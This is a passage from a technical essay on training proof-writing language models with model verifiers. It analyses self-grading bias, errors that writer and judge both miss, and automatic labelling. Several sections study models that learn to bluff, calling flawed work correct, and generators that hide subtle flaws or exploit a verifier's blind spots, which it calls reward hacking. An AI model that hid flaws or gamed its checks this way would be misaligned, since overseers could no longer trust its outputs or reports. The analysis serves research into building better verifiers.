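NVIDIA's reinforcement-learning specialist also became stricter without clearly becoming a better judge. On 300 proofs, with eight unanimous readings required to accept one, it wrongly accepted 12.4% of flawed proofs, compared with 31.6% for the general model it started from. But it wrongly rejected 64.2% of sound proofs, up from 22.8%. (A panel of other models decided which proofs were sound. The comparison isn't entirely fair either, because the specialist's own scores helped to determine which proofs were in the sample.)

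Chen and colleagues also compared ways of combining the two kinds of training. Alternating between periods of solving and judging gave average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three models, from smallest to largest. Combining both objectives in every training step gave 21.1%, 28.5% and 37.2%, which for the largest model was worse than training only to solve. DeepSeek combines both rewards in every step of the generator's training, so its method resembles the weaker option, although it also trains the verifier in separate stages. The differences are only a few points, and results from small models that solve problems with numerical answers may not apply to large models that write proofs.

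### When the reward teaches bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when only one of two possible verdicts can be checked. In one of their tasks, a model must say whether a Python function is correct. If it says the function has a bug, it must give an input on which the function fails, and it earns r if a test confirms this. If it says the function is correct, it earns b without any check, so it always earns b for calling a buggy function correct.

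Let p be the probability that the model's proposed input exposes the bug. An honest attempt earns pr on average and the bluff earns b, so honesty should survive when pr is greater than b. If r is 1 and b is 0.5, a model whose inputs work 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average from honest attempts and should stay honest. If its inputs work only 40% of the time, honest attempts earn 0.4 on average, and training should teach it to bluff.

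Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction in seven combinations of model and task, including logic puzzles and school arithmetic. Runs with a starting ratio well below 1 usually ended with the model bluffing almost all the time, and no run that started above 1 did. When the ratio started just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved fast enough. In all four runs that started at 0.95 on one logic task, honesty fell at first and then recovered to 68–85%, because p had risen from 0.77 to about 0.86, which raised the ratio above 1.

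They repeated these runs but rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward as at the start of training. All four runs collapsed into bluffing. Rewarding the model for admitting a flaw without checking whether the flaw is real has a similar weakness, because finding real flaws more often wouldn't raise its reward. This is a good argument for including R_meta in DeepSeek's formula.

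A larger reward for honesty was not always better. At a ratio of 3, two code models began to report bugs that weren't there, and the share of correct programs they recognised as correct fell from 80% and 74% before training to 45% and 52%. Rewarding honest verdicts more at first and less later worked better. On the harder logic task, models trained at a ratio of 0.92 from the start fell to 4–15% honesty and ended at 20–47%, but models that had first trained on a reward for verified answers alone stayed above 67%.

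The collapsed models still carried information that distinguished the cases. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's activations before training, still separated the two kinds of logic puzzle well after the model had begun to give the same answer to both. So when a generator calls a flawed proof correct, its activations may still contain signs of the flaw. These experiments used models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the measured thresholds rest on a single run.

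The same comparison can be made for DeepSeek's reward (this is again a derivation). Take a flawed proof that deserves a 0, and let m be the probability that the verifier misses the flaw and gives it a 1. The proof's own reward is the same whatever the generator claims, so only the self-assessment term matters. Claiming that the proof is correct earns 0.24m on average. Admitting the flaw earns 0.24(1 − m)a, where a is the average mark that the meta-verifier gives the critique. Honesty pays more when

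$$\frac{(1-m)\,a}{m} > 1$$

Even a generator that describes a flaw perfectly (a = 1) earns more by admitting it only if the verifier catches such flaws more than half the time. If the verifier misses an obvious flaw 5% of the time, admitting it earns 0.228 and falsely claiming the proof is correct earns 0.012. If the verifier misses a subtle flaw 60% of the time, admitting it earns 0.096 and the false claim earns 0.144, so the generator learns to hide such flaws until someone trains a better verifier.

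## Bias and shared errors when one model writes and judges

DeepSeek's generator starts each training stage as a copy of the verifier that scores its proofs. People often call the resulting risk self-grading bias, a term that covers three different problems. The verifier may score proofs higher when they are written in its own style. Both models may fail to detect the same kinds of errors, so the verifier passes mistakes that the generator missed. Training may also reward the generator for getting the verifier's approval, which teaches it to produce whatever the verifier passes.

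Each problem would leave a different pattern in the data. Suppose a judge reads proofs by the generator and by some other model, and mathematicians have already sorted the proofs into sound and flawed. These are the shares it might pass (the numbers are invented):

| | Generator's sound proofs | Other model's sound proofs | Generator's flawed proofs | Other model's flawed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
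| Taste for its own style | 90% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Shared blind spots | 85% | 85% | 50% | 30% |
| Reward for approval, early in training | 85% | 85% | 30% | 30% |
| Reward for approval, late in training | 85% | 85% | 60% | 30% |

A judge's preference for a certain writing style raises the scores of both sound and flawed proofs. Shared blind spots, which are errors the model misses both when writing and when judging, raise the scores of flawed proofs only. Rewarding the generator for the judge's approval has effects that emerge during training, and this can happen even when the judge is an unrelated model with fixed weights.

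### Do judges favour their own family?

The most direct test on proofs comes from *QEDBENCH*. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and human experts and seven model judges graded them on a scale from 0 to 1. The team then fitted a regression, which can be written as

$$\text{score}_{jp} = \beta\,h_p + a_j + \gamma\,s_{jp} + u_p + \varepsilon_{jp}$$

where h_p is the experts' score for proof p, a_j is the general strictness of judge j, and s_jp is 1 if the judge and the writer belong to the same model family and 0 otherwise. The term u_p adjusts for proofs that judges in general score unusually high or low, and ε_jp is the leftover noise. The family effect is γ, estimated separately for each family.

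It was −0.014 for DeepSeek, −0.009 for GPT, −0.002 for Claude and +0.033 for Gemini. The team calls these effects negligible, and they are small compared with the judges' general leniency. GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched the experts best across most subjects, passed 38% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%.

I would not dismiss the Gemini figure, though.

Gemini is the only family in which the same model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, both wrote and judged proofs. In the other families, the judge was a different model from the same family, such as Claude Opus 4.5 grading Claude Sonnet 4.5. The effect is also an average over good and bad proofs. The experts passed 86% of Gemini's proofs, so if the whole effect fell on the other 14%, it would add about 0.24 points to each of them, roughly the step from 0.5 to 0.75. The team doesn't report whether the effect was concentrated there.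 The regression also cannot detect errors that all the judges share, because u_p absorbs them.

A model judge can also be biased towards proofs from outside its own family. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) compared model and human grades for proofs from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's o4-mini clearly favoured proofs by OpenAI models. Claude 3.7, made by a competitor, also favoured them, by 8.1%, while OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer points. In *QEDBENCH*, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting (correlations of 0.17 and 0.16), although neither family had written any of the proofs.

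Studies outside proof-writing report larger effects. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses tasks whose answers a program can check. In one, 12 models judged whether code would pass particular tests. The paper divides each judge's false-accept rate on its own code by its average rate on code from unrelated model families, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, even though it judged 97% of the tests correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8 and Qwen3 235B had 0.8. On a test of following simple instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, most of them only slightly.

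A ratio of 20 may reflect shared errors rather than the model's bias toward its own code, since whether code passes a test is an objective matter. If GPT-5 misreads a problem and writes code with a bug, the same misreading can lead it to predict that the code will pass.

Models may also appear to prefer their own work because a strong model fails only on hard problems, where any judge would struggle. Pombal and colleagues checked this by sorting the code into four groups by how often all 12 judges got it right. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three groups and fell to 0 in the easiest. But gpt-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty can explain much of the apparent self-preference.

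### Why hard questions look like self-preference

The same confusion arises with weak models, which answer hard questions wrongly and also judge answers to them poorly. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and can't tell which answers to the other 20 are right, so it votes at random on those. Asked to choose between its own wrong answer and a correct one, it picks its own half the time. It would pick anyone else's wrong answer just as often, so this result doesn't show that it prefers its own answers, even though it looks like a strong preference.

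Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this directly. Whenever a judge had given a wrong answer, they replaced it with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how the vote changed. Only the difference between the two votes counts as self-preference:

$$\Delta = P(\text{vote for own wrong answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's wrong answer})$$

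Over 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. On the MATH-500 problems, Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own wrong answers 31% of the time, but voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 54% of the time and for others' 34%, so a real preference of 20 percentage points remained, though on only 20 questions. More of the measured preference tended to remain in larger models, which matters because proof verifiers are usually large.

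The control doesn't fully separate the judge's taste from its blind spots, since another model's answer may be wrong for a different reason. Roytburg and colleagues also used only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. The results were similar but noisier, which suggests that the remaining preference doesn't come only from repeating the same wrong answer.

It is less clear whether longer reasoning helps. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges showed harmful self-preference less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. With the new control, Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results, and the Qwen models favoured themselves more after reasoning step by step.

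Some models favour other models' answers over their own. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of similar quality to 100 everyday requests. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. Of 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three did neither to a meaningful degree. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Two other models decided which answers were similar in quality, so some of the measured bias may reflect real differences in quality that those two missed.

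These results suggest that a model's general bias toward its own writing is a modest problem for proof verification. The bias varies by model, is sometimes reversed, and is small in the one controlled study of proofs.

### Errors that the writer and the judge both miss

There is better evidence for shared blind spots. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of problem with checkable answers and measured the generation-verification gap for different pairings of model and verifier. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from using a verifier from another family. The gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other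 families.

Lu and colleagues suggest that one reason is that modern reasoning models already check their work as they write, so the mistakes that remain are the ones this checking missed. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their outputs and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in its drafts and can spot 70 of them. It fixes those 70 and submits work containing the other 30. If the same model acts as the verifier, it will miss nearly all 30, even though it catches 70% of mistakes in general. An equally skilled verifier whose errors were independent of the first model's would catch about 21. DeepSeek's reward for accurate self-assessment encourages the model to check its drafts this way before submission, using the verifier's own standard. The better that training works, the larger the share of remaining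 flaws the verifier will miss.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested for shared errors using questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how hard each model's errors were to spot. Every judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A judge that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 50% to 79% of its own. Because the test used only wrong answers, it can't rule out that the judges' preference for their own style contributed.

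*Hard2Verify* (2025) comes closer to proof verification. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and people labelled each step as correct or incorrect. Gemini was least reliable at finding errors in its own solutions, probably because those errors were harder to spot, since GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. Gemini's verdicts on correct steps hint at a bias toward its own work, since it accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's.

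### NVIDIA's audit of 300 proofs

The most detailed evidence on proofs comes from NVIDIA's Olympiad system, which uses a general Nemotron model and two specialists. Moshkov and colleagues took 300 proofs that these three models had written for a development set of 30 problems. The sample contained all 25 proofs that the system's verifiers had accepted and 275 others spread across the range of verifier scores. Each model verified every proof eight times.

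The team used a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to decide which proofs were correct. Each model graded each proof out of 7. If the three grades were within two points of each other, the lowest one counted. Otherwise, all three models graded the proof again after reading each other's assessments, and the lowest new grade counted. A proof counted as correct only if its final grade was 7.

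| Models judging | Full marks needed | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning specialist | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Imitation specialist | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| General model and imitation specialist | 16 of 16 | 3.4% | 75.6% |
| Both specialists (used in the competition) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |
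| Both specialists | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both specialists | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

These rates imply that about 123 of the proofs were correct and 177 were not. The competition panel accepted two of the 177 incorrect proofs but rejected 100 of the 123 correct ones. Relaxing its rule to 14 of 16 would have recovered about 27 correct proofs and admitted about 28 incorrect ones. The sample contains unusually many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the rates are useful for comparing panels but don't show how often each panel would err on ordinary output.

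Such a strict panel makes sense in a search, where accepting a flawed proof ends work on the problem but rejecting a sound one only delays it. It would be much less attractive as a training reward, because the generator would get full marks for fewer than one in five of its sound proofs.

In the audit, the imitation specialist accepted eight incorrect proofs. The general model accepted six of those eight (75%), compared with 31.6% of incorrect proofs overall. The reinforcement-learning specialist accepted two (25%), compared with 12.4% overall. So both models were about twice as likely as usual to accept an incorrect proof that the imitation specialist had accepted. Eight proofs is a tiny sample, and some of the overlap must come from flaws that are hard for anyone to see. But the reinforcement-learning specialist rejected six of the eight, so two models with the same starting point can make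 usefully different mistakes if their training differs.

Both incorrect proofs that the competition panel accepted had received full marks in all 24 passes. The jury gave one 6 out of 7 because of a minor slip in the use of quantifiers, and gave the other, which contained the invalid column-swapping argument, a 0. No voting rule could have rejected either proof without also rejecting every correct proof that received the same marks.

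Nemotron models wrote every proof in the sample, so the audit can't show whether they judged their own proofs more leniently than proofs from other sources. It does show that judges from other model families can find a fatal flaw that judges from one family missed in 24 readings.

### When the outside jury is wrong too

The jurors are models, so their mistakes can become errors in the audit. If all three overlook a flaw, the audit counts a false accept as a correct decision, and the actual false-accept rate is higher than 1.1%. Taking the lowest grade makes this less likely but false objections more likely, as with MiniMax's judges.

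Moshkov and colleagues compared both sets of judges with the official human graders at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. NVIDIA's own verifier and the outside jury each scored the system at about 32 points, two more than the graders did. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that both sets of judges overlook some of the same errors.

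That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The judges gave the two proofs roughly four points out of a possible 14 combined, so neither set of judges took them for complete solutions. The system's unanimity rule hadn't accepted either proof, and the search on both problems ran until the time limit. The jury also worked without the official marking scheme, which could by itself explain a two-point disagreement, because olympiad schemes can restrict which partial results earn points.

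The verifier's scores were still informative on Problem 6. When the team continued the search after the contest, it found a new solution that the verifier scored higher than the submitted one. Independent mathematicians, also working without the official scheme, gave the new solution 4 out of 7.

Larger studies on other tasks leave less doubt that models from different families make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 items with known labels. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The study converts the overlap into an effective number of independent judges,

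$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. Repeated readings by one model can add even less. In *Hard2Verify*, a majority vote over up to 16 quick readings by gpt-oss-20B hardly improved its score for checking steps, but letting the model reason for longer raised the score from 59.7 to 70.9.

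### What a separate judge fixes

Using a judge from another model family removes the generator's bias toward its own style from the reward. The new judge has its own biases, such as a preference for dense notation, and the generator can learn to satisfy those instead. For proofs, replacing one bias with the other probably matters little, because the family effects in *QEDBENCH* were small.

A separate judge helps more with blind spots, but only to the extent that its errors differ from the writer's. Models with different names can still share errors. SU-01, for example, was trained to imitate one DeepSeek model and judged by another, so it may have picked up some of its judge's blind spots. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured models trained on text the judges had written.

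Rewarding a generator for a fixed judge's approval also rewards the flaws the judge misses, even if the two models are unrelated. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make generators exploit their judges sooner, but they haven't tested this.

A judge whose scores never enter the reward can help reveal whether a generator is learning only to please its training judge. While training its reinforcement-learning specialist, NVIDIA used GPT-5.5 to grade the specialist's proofs for 133 separate problems. The training reward and GPT-5.5's grades both rose quickly. If the specialist had learned only to please its training judge, GPT-5.5's grades should have levelled off while the reward kept climbing. But *AdvancedMathBench* found that GPT-5.5 misses flaws too, so its grades could also rise if the specialist were learning to make mistakes that both judges miss.

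## Labelling new proofs automatically to retrain the verifier

As DeepSeek's generator improves, its proofs become harder to judge, so the team retrains the verifier between rounds. These harder proofs are the most useful training data for the next verifier, but only if the team can tell which are flawed.

Experts can label new proofs, but slowly. When Yang and colleagues tested their ProofVerifier models, four undergraduates took about 90 hours to mark 864 proofs of competition problems. Two of them read each proof, and a third settled disagreements. At that rate, marking one new proof for each of DeepSeek's 17,503 problems would take about 1,800 hours, and the work would start again in the next round. Shao and colleagues add that marking takes longer as the problems get harder and the errors subtler.

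DeepSeek first tried to speed up the experts' work by having the verifier write several critiques of each proof, so that the experts could start from a list of possible faults. Much of their work was then deciding whether those faults were real. The meta-verifier already does this, so DeepSeek let it take over.

### The labelling rule

The procedure has three settings, called n, m and k:

1. The verifier makes n independent passes over the proof, writing a critique and a score each time.
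2. For every critique that reports a fault (a score of 0 or 0.5), the meta-verifier makes m assessments. If a majority confirm the critique's findings, the critique counts as upheld.
3. The procedure takes the lowest score that any critique gave. If at least k of the critiques with that score are upheld, it becomes the proof's label.
4. If none of the critiques that report a fault are upheld, the label is 1.
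5. In every other case, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

The third step can leave a proof without a label even when most of the evidence agrees. Suppose n is 8 and k is 2. Three critiques give the proof 0.5 for a real gap, one gives it 0 for an invented error, and four report no problems. The meta-verifier upholds the first three and rejects the fourth. The lowest score is 0, but no upheld critique supports it, so the proof doesn't get the 0.5 label it deserves.

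The rule labels a proof flawed if just k critiques are upheld, but it upholds a critique only if a majority of assessments agree with it. This makes sense if subtle flaws are rarely found but fairly easy to confirm. If each assessment wrongly upholds an invented fault 20% of the time, a majority of five independent assessments does so about 6% of the time. But a majority vote raises the error rate when each assessment is more likely to be wrong than right. If an invented fault is plausible enough that each assessment upholds it 60% of the time, a majority of five upholds it 68% of the time.

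### A worked example with 64 passes

Shao and colleagues don't give their values of n, m and k, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose n is 64 and a proof contains a flaw that each pass has a 20% chance of catching. If the passes are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is

$$0.8^{64} \approx 6 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about 6 in 10 million. A verifier that overlooks a flaw four times out of five can therefore label the proof almost perfectly. A majority vote over the same 64 scores would be useless, since fewer than one vote in a million would go against the proof.

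Retraining can then make the verifier this reliable in a single pass. Once the proof has the right label, the 20% of critiques that catch the flaw get a higher reward than the 80% that miss it, so the next verifier should catch similar flaws more often.

The danger for a correct proof is that 64 passes provide 64 chances to invent a fault. Suppose each pass invents one 10% of the time, and the meta-verifier's majority wrongly upholds 5% of those. Each pass then has a 0.5% chance of producing an upheld false objection. With k = 1, the chance of mislabelling the proof is

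$$1 - 0.995^{64} \approx 27\%$$

With k = 2 it falls to about 4%, assuming the false objections give the same score. They don't have to name the same fault, because k counts critiques. In another 23% of cases, exactly one false objection survives and the proof gets no label.

A higher k also makes it harder to label subtle flaws. The next table uses n = 64 and k = 2, and assumes that the meta-verifier confirms every real fault the verifier reports and that the verifier reports no false ones.

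| Chance that one pass catches the flaw | Labelled correct | No label | Labelled flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.0001% | 0.001% | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 4% | 13% | 84% |
| 2% | 27% | 36% | 37% |
| 1% | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

More passes would help with the flaws in the middle rows, but only if k rose too. With 256 passes, the procedure would label a flawed proof correct less than 1% of the time if each pass had a 2% chance of catching the flaw. But if k stayed at 2, it would also mislabel 37% of correct proofs.

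### What repeated passes catch in practice

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of rejecting a proof if any pass reports an error. This is DeepSeek's rule with k = 1 and no meta-verifier. The paper used the same balanced score as *AdvancedMathBench*. With 12 passes, the score rose from 0.78 to 0.87 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.52 to 0.77 for the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B. Majority voting had almost no effect, which is consistent with the calculation above.

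They also tried a progressive method that checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With at most seven checks per proof, it scored 0.85 with GPT-5-mini at about a fifth of the cost of 12 full readings, and 0.79 with Qwen at just over a quarter. DeepSeek's procedure only repeats full readings. Checking smaller pieces might be a better use of the same computing budget, because a model directed to six lines may find a gap that it misses when reading the whole proof.

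Labelling proofs with a model is much cheaper than paying experts to do it. One reading by GPT-5-mini cost 0.6 cents. At that price, 64 readings of one proof for each of DeepSeek's problems would cost about $6,700, not counting meta-verification.

Rejecting on any reported error also produces false rejects, and Huang and colleagues examined some of these by hand on a set of olympiad proofs with human grades:

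| Model | False rejects examined | Critical error that the graders had missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15 | 1 | 1 | 13 |

The samples are small, and Huang and colleagues were judging objections that supported their own method. Still, the difference between the models is large. A meta-verifier has much more to filter out when the verifier is weak. With a strong verifier, the harder question is whether a minor error should count at all, which DeepSeek's middle grade partly addresses.

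Majority voting can sometimes help. Rahman and colleagues' ScalePRM method takes a majority vote over 16 judgements of each step. To check the resulting labels, they marked the 788 steps in 75 solutions themselves, without seeing the model's labels. The majority agreed with them on 89% of steps, and a single judgement on 76%. Labels from the majority vote also trained a slightly better verifier than labels from a model given the correct final answer (67.5 against 66.4 on ProcessBench). The model with the answer tended to approve flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and to fault sound steps when it was wrong.

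These solutions were much shorter than olympiad proofs. A majority vote works when most judgements of a step are right, but on a hard proof most passes may miss the one step that matters.

### Flaws that no pass can see

The figure of 6 in 10 million is correct only if the passes are independent. The same model checks the same text in each pass, so a flaw missed in one pass is more likely to be missed in the next.

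*AdvancedMathBench* shows that repeated passes by a verifier can be far from independent. A single pass by its trained verifier wrongly accepted 23% of flawed proofs. If the passes were independent and every flaw were equally easy to spot, eight passes would all accept only about 8 flawed proofs in a million, but the actual figure was 15%. Mistakes on valid proofs were just as persistent. One pass accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, and eight independent passes would all accept only 19%, but the actual figure was 79.4%. The test had only 94 proofs, but sampling error could not plausibly explain gaps this large.

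An average detection rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose that half of all flaws have a 40% chance of being caught on each pass, and the other half are never caught. The average is still 20%, but after 64 passes the procedure labels half of the flawed proofs as correct, and more passes would not reduce that share.

The meta-verifier checks only the flaws that critiques report, so it can't catch a flaw that they all miss. A label of 1 therefore means only that, in n attempts, this verifier reported no flaw that this meta-verifier would confirm.

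Retraining then reinforces the oversight. Suppose that, during the next round of verifier training, one of eight critiques of such a proof identifies the flaw and gives a score of 0. Because the label is 1, the accurate critique gets no reward, while the seven that find no fault get the full reward. GRPO gives the accurate critique an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. The new verifier is therefore less likely to detect the flaw, and it rewards the generator for proofs that contain it. Those proofs get the label 1 in the following round as well.

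No published experiment measures this loop on proofs, but *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar one on problems with numerical answers. It examined a method in which a model answers a problem many times and the most common answer serves as the label. With a small Qwen model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80% during training, while the share of correct labels stayed near 70%.

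The rewards start out more accurate than the labels because most wrong answers still correctly earn nothing. Suppose the right answer is 6, but among 16 attempts five give 12, one gives 6, and the other ten are scattered. The label is 12, the most common answer. The ten scattered attempts correctly earn nothing, so only six of the 16 rewards are wrong. Training then makes 12 more common. Once 15 attempts give 12 and one gives 6, all 16 rewards are wrong, yet the label looks more trustworthy because more of the attempts agree.

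Pan and colleagues tried discarding problems on which few attempts agreed. The labels improved at first, but the advantage disappeared as the model became more consistent, and the rewards never got more accurate. The filter couldn't remove errors that the attempts agreed on. DeepSeek's procedure has the same weakness when all n passes miss the flaw in a proof.

Adding a verifier that read the reasoning worked better. The same model learned to verify by treating the most common answer as correct and the rarest as wrong. Label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%, and reward accuracy stayed above 90%. The share of wrong answers that the verifier filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, though it also discarded about 5% of right ones. This is encouraging for DeepSeek, since it shows that a verifier can improve on the noisy labels it learns from. But the verifier still missed about half of the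 wrong answers, and it learned from rare answers that were usually wrong, which proofs don't provide.

DeepSeek's verifier also gains skills from its merge with the generator, which should reduce some of its blind spots, but training on the automatic labels tends to reinforce them.

A check that doesn't depend on the verifier would break the loop. The LeanPRM method of Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gets its labels from Lean, and its errors are mostly correct proofs labelled incorrect. In an audit of 99 proofs before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed only one of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. DeepSeek's errors tend to go the other way, because its procedure gives a label of 0 or 0.5 when several assessments have confirmed a specific fault, and a label of 1 when it has failed to find one.

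Using Lean to check a sample of the proofs that DeepSeek labels 1 would therefore test its less reliable labels. Each proof would need a Lean version that follows the same argument, and writing one is still difficult. Outside language models are easier to use than Lean but less independent. Four leading commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of LeanPRM's 200 test proofs, although some of the test set's labels for those proofs may be wrong.

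### The proofs that get no label

Like ProofVerifier's unanimity filter, discarding disputed proofs removes many of the proofs the verifier most needs to learn from. The following example applies the earlier rates to 1,000 new proofs, with n = 64 and k = 2. For simplicity, it assumes that the verifier reports nonexistent faults only in correct proofs.

| Type of proof | Number | Labelled correct | No label | Labelled flawed |
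|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 435 | 140 | 25 |
| Flaw that a pass catches 20% of the time | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Flaw that a pass catches 2% of the time | 100 | 27 | 36 | 37 |

The procedure labels 824 proofs and gets 94% of them right. But it labels only 64 of the 100 proofs with subtle flaws, 37 as incorrect and 27 as correct. Training on these labels would often teach the next verifier to accept subtle flaws, which a better generator will produce more often.

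The discarded proofs include 140 correct ones that drew a convincing but false objection. Without them, the verifier has fewer examples from which to learn to reject such objections. It already finds little to object to in the correct proofs that are kept, so it may remain too strict with unusual but sound arguments.

*AdvancedMathBench* instead looks for disagreement. A model judges each proof several times, and the team measures the uncertainty (entropy) of the verdicts. They discard proofs with trivially clear verdicts, and experts label the plausible ones on which the model's verdicts differ. The experts therefore work on the proofs where the model's own labels are least reliable. But many of these disputed proofs turned out to be wrong, which explains why training on more of them made the verifier too strict.

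Neither kind of selection helps with flaws that every pass misses. A filter that keeps proofs on which the passes agree will keep these flawed proofs with the wrong label, and one that selects for disagreement will leave them out. Finding them requires experts or some other outside check of proofs where the passes agree.

Yang and colleagues did something similar when they checked samples of ProofVerifier's training data by hand. They dropped any batch in which agreement between people and models fell below 75% in the first check, 80% in the second or 90% in the third. Twelve of 30 batches failed, even though the models had been unanimous about every proof in them.

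### The last two rounds

The automatic procedure supplied all the labels in the last two training rounds, so the disputed proofs presumably went unused rather than going to experts. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't say how many proofs the experts checked, how those proofs were chosen, or how often the labels were right.

The example with 1,000 proofs shows why these details matter. Experts checking a random sample would agree with about 94% of the labels, and might reasonably call that good agreement. They would be unlikely to notice that the procedure had mislabelled 42% of the subtly flawed proofs it kept, because such proofs make up less than a twelfth of the sample.

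The sample size also limits the conclusion. If experts checked 30 labels and found no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. With 300 labels, the upper limit would be about 1%. Yang and colleagues calculated that a batch that only just met the requirements of their own audit would have a true agreement rate above 79.1%, with 90% confidence.

The graders' errors that Huang and colleagues found suggest that experts may also miss the same subtle flaws as the verifier. Similarly, GPT-5 used the progressive method to label one of that team's test sets, so a model that uses the same method may score well on that set partly by repeating GPT-5's mistakes.

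Planting flaws would provide a cleaner test, as it did in OpenAI's work on code critiques. Mathematicians could take proofs they had checked carefully, introduce errors of varying subtlety, and run the full labelling procedure on the results. The share of altered proofs labelled 1 would directly measure how often the procedure trains the verifier to accept a flaw, at least for the kinds of flaw people think to plant.

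## How generators have exploited their verifiers

A verifier that seldom makes mistakes can still give most of its rewards to wrong proofs. Suppose that 2% of a generator's proofs are correct, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it accepts 18 of the 20 correct ones and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so about 73% of the rewarded proofs are wrong. In general, if a share π of the proofs is correct, and the verifier accepts a share a of the correct proofs and a share f of the wrong ones, then

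$$\text{wrong share of rewarded proofs} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f + \pi a}$$

For only 10% of rewarded proofs to be wrong, the verifier would have to accept no more than about 0.2% of wrong proofs. With a better generator that got half of its proofs right, only about 5% of rewarded proofs would be wrong even without a stricter verifier, provided that the flaws in its wrong proofs were no harder to spot.

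A stricter verifier doesn't necessarily help, because it may also accept fewer correct proofs. In the audit by Moshkov and colleagues, the competition panel accepted only 1.1% of incorrect proofs, but it also accepted only about 19% of the correct ones. At those rates it would accept about 4 correct and 11 wrong proofs out of the same 1,000, so 74% of the rewarded proofs would be wrong. (The audit included unusually many difficult proofs, so the panel would probably do better than this on ordinary output.)

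Training can still work with many wrong rewards if the verifier's errors are random. In the first example, a correct proof earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.05, and the mean over all proofs is 0.067. Because wrong proofs earn slightly less on average than the overall mean, training still favours correct ones, though slowly and with a lot of noise.

Suppose the 49 wrong proofs the verifier accepts all share a feature, such as a confident closing section, and the verifier accepts every wrong proof with that feature. The false-accept rate is still 5%, but each of these proofs now earns a reward of 1, which is more than a correct proof earns on average, and there are more than twice as many of them as correct proofs. The generator can raise its reward by writing more proofs with confident closing sections, whether or not the mathematics improves. Raising the reward without improving what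 it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

### MiniMax's M2 training

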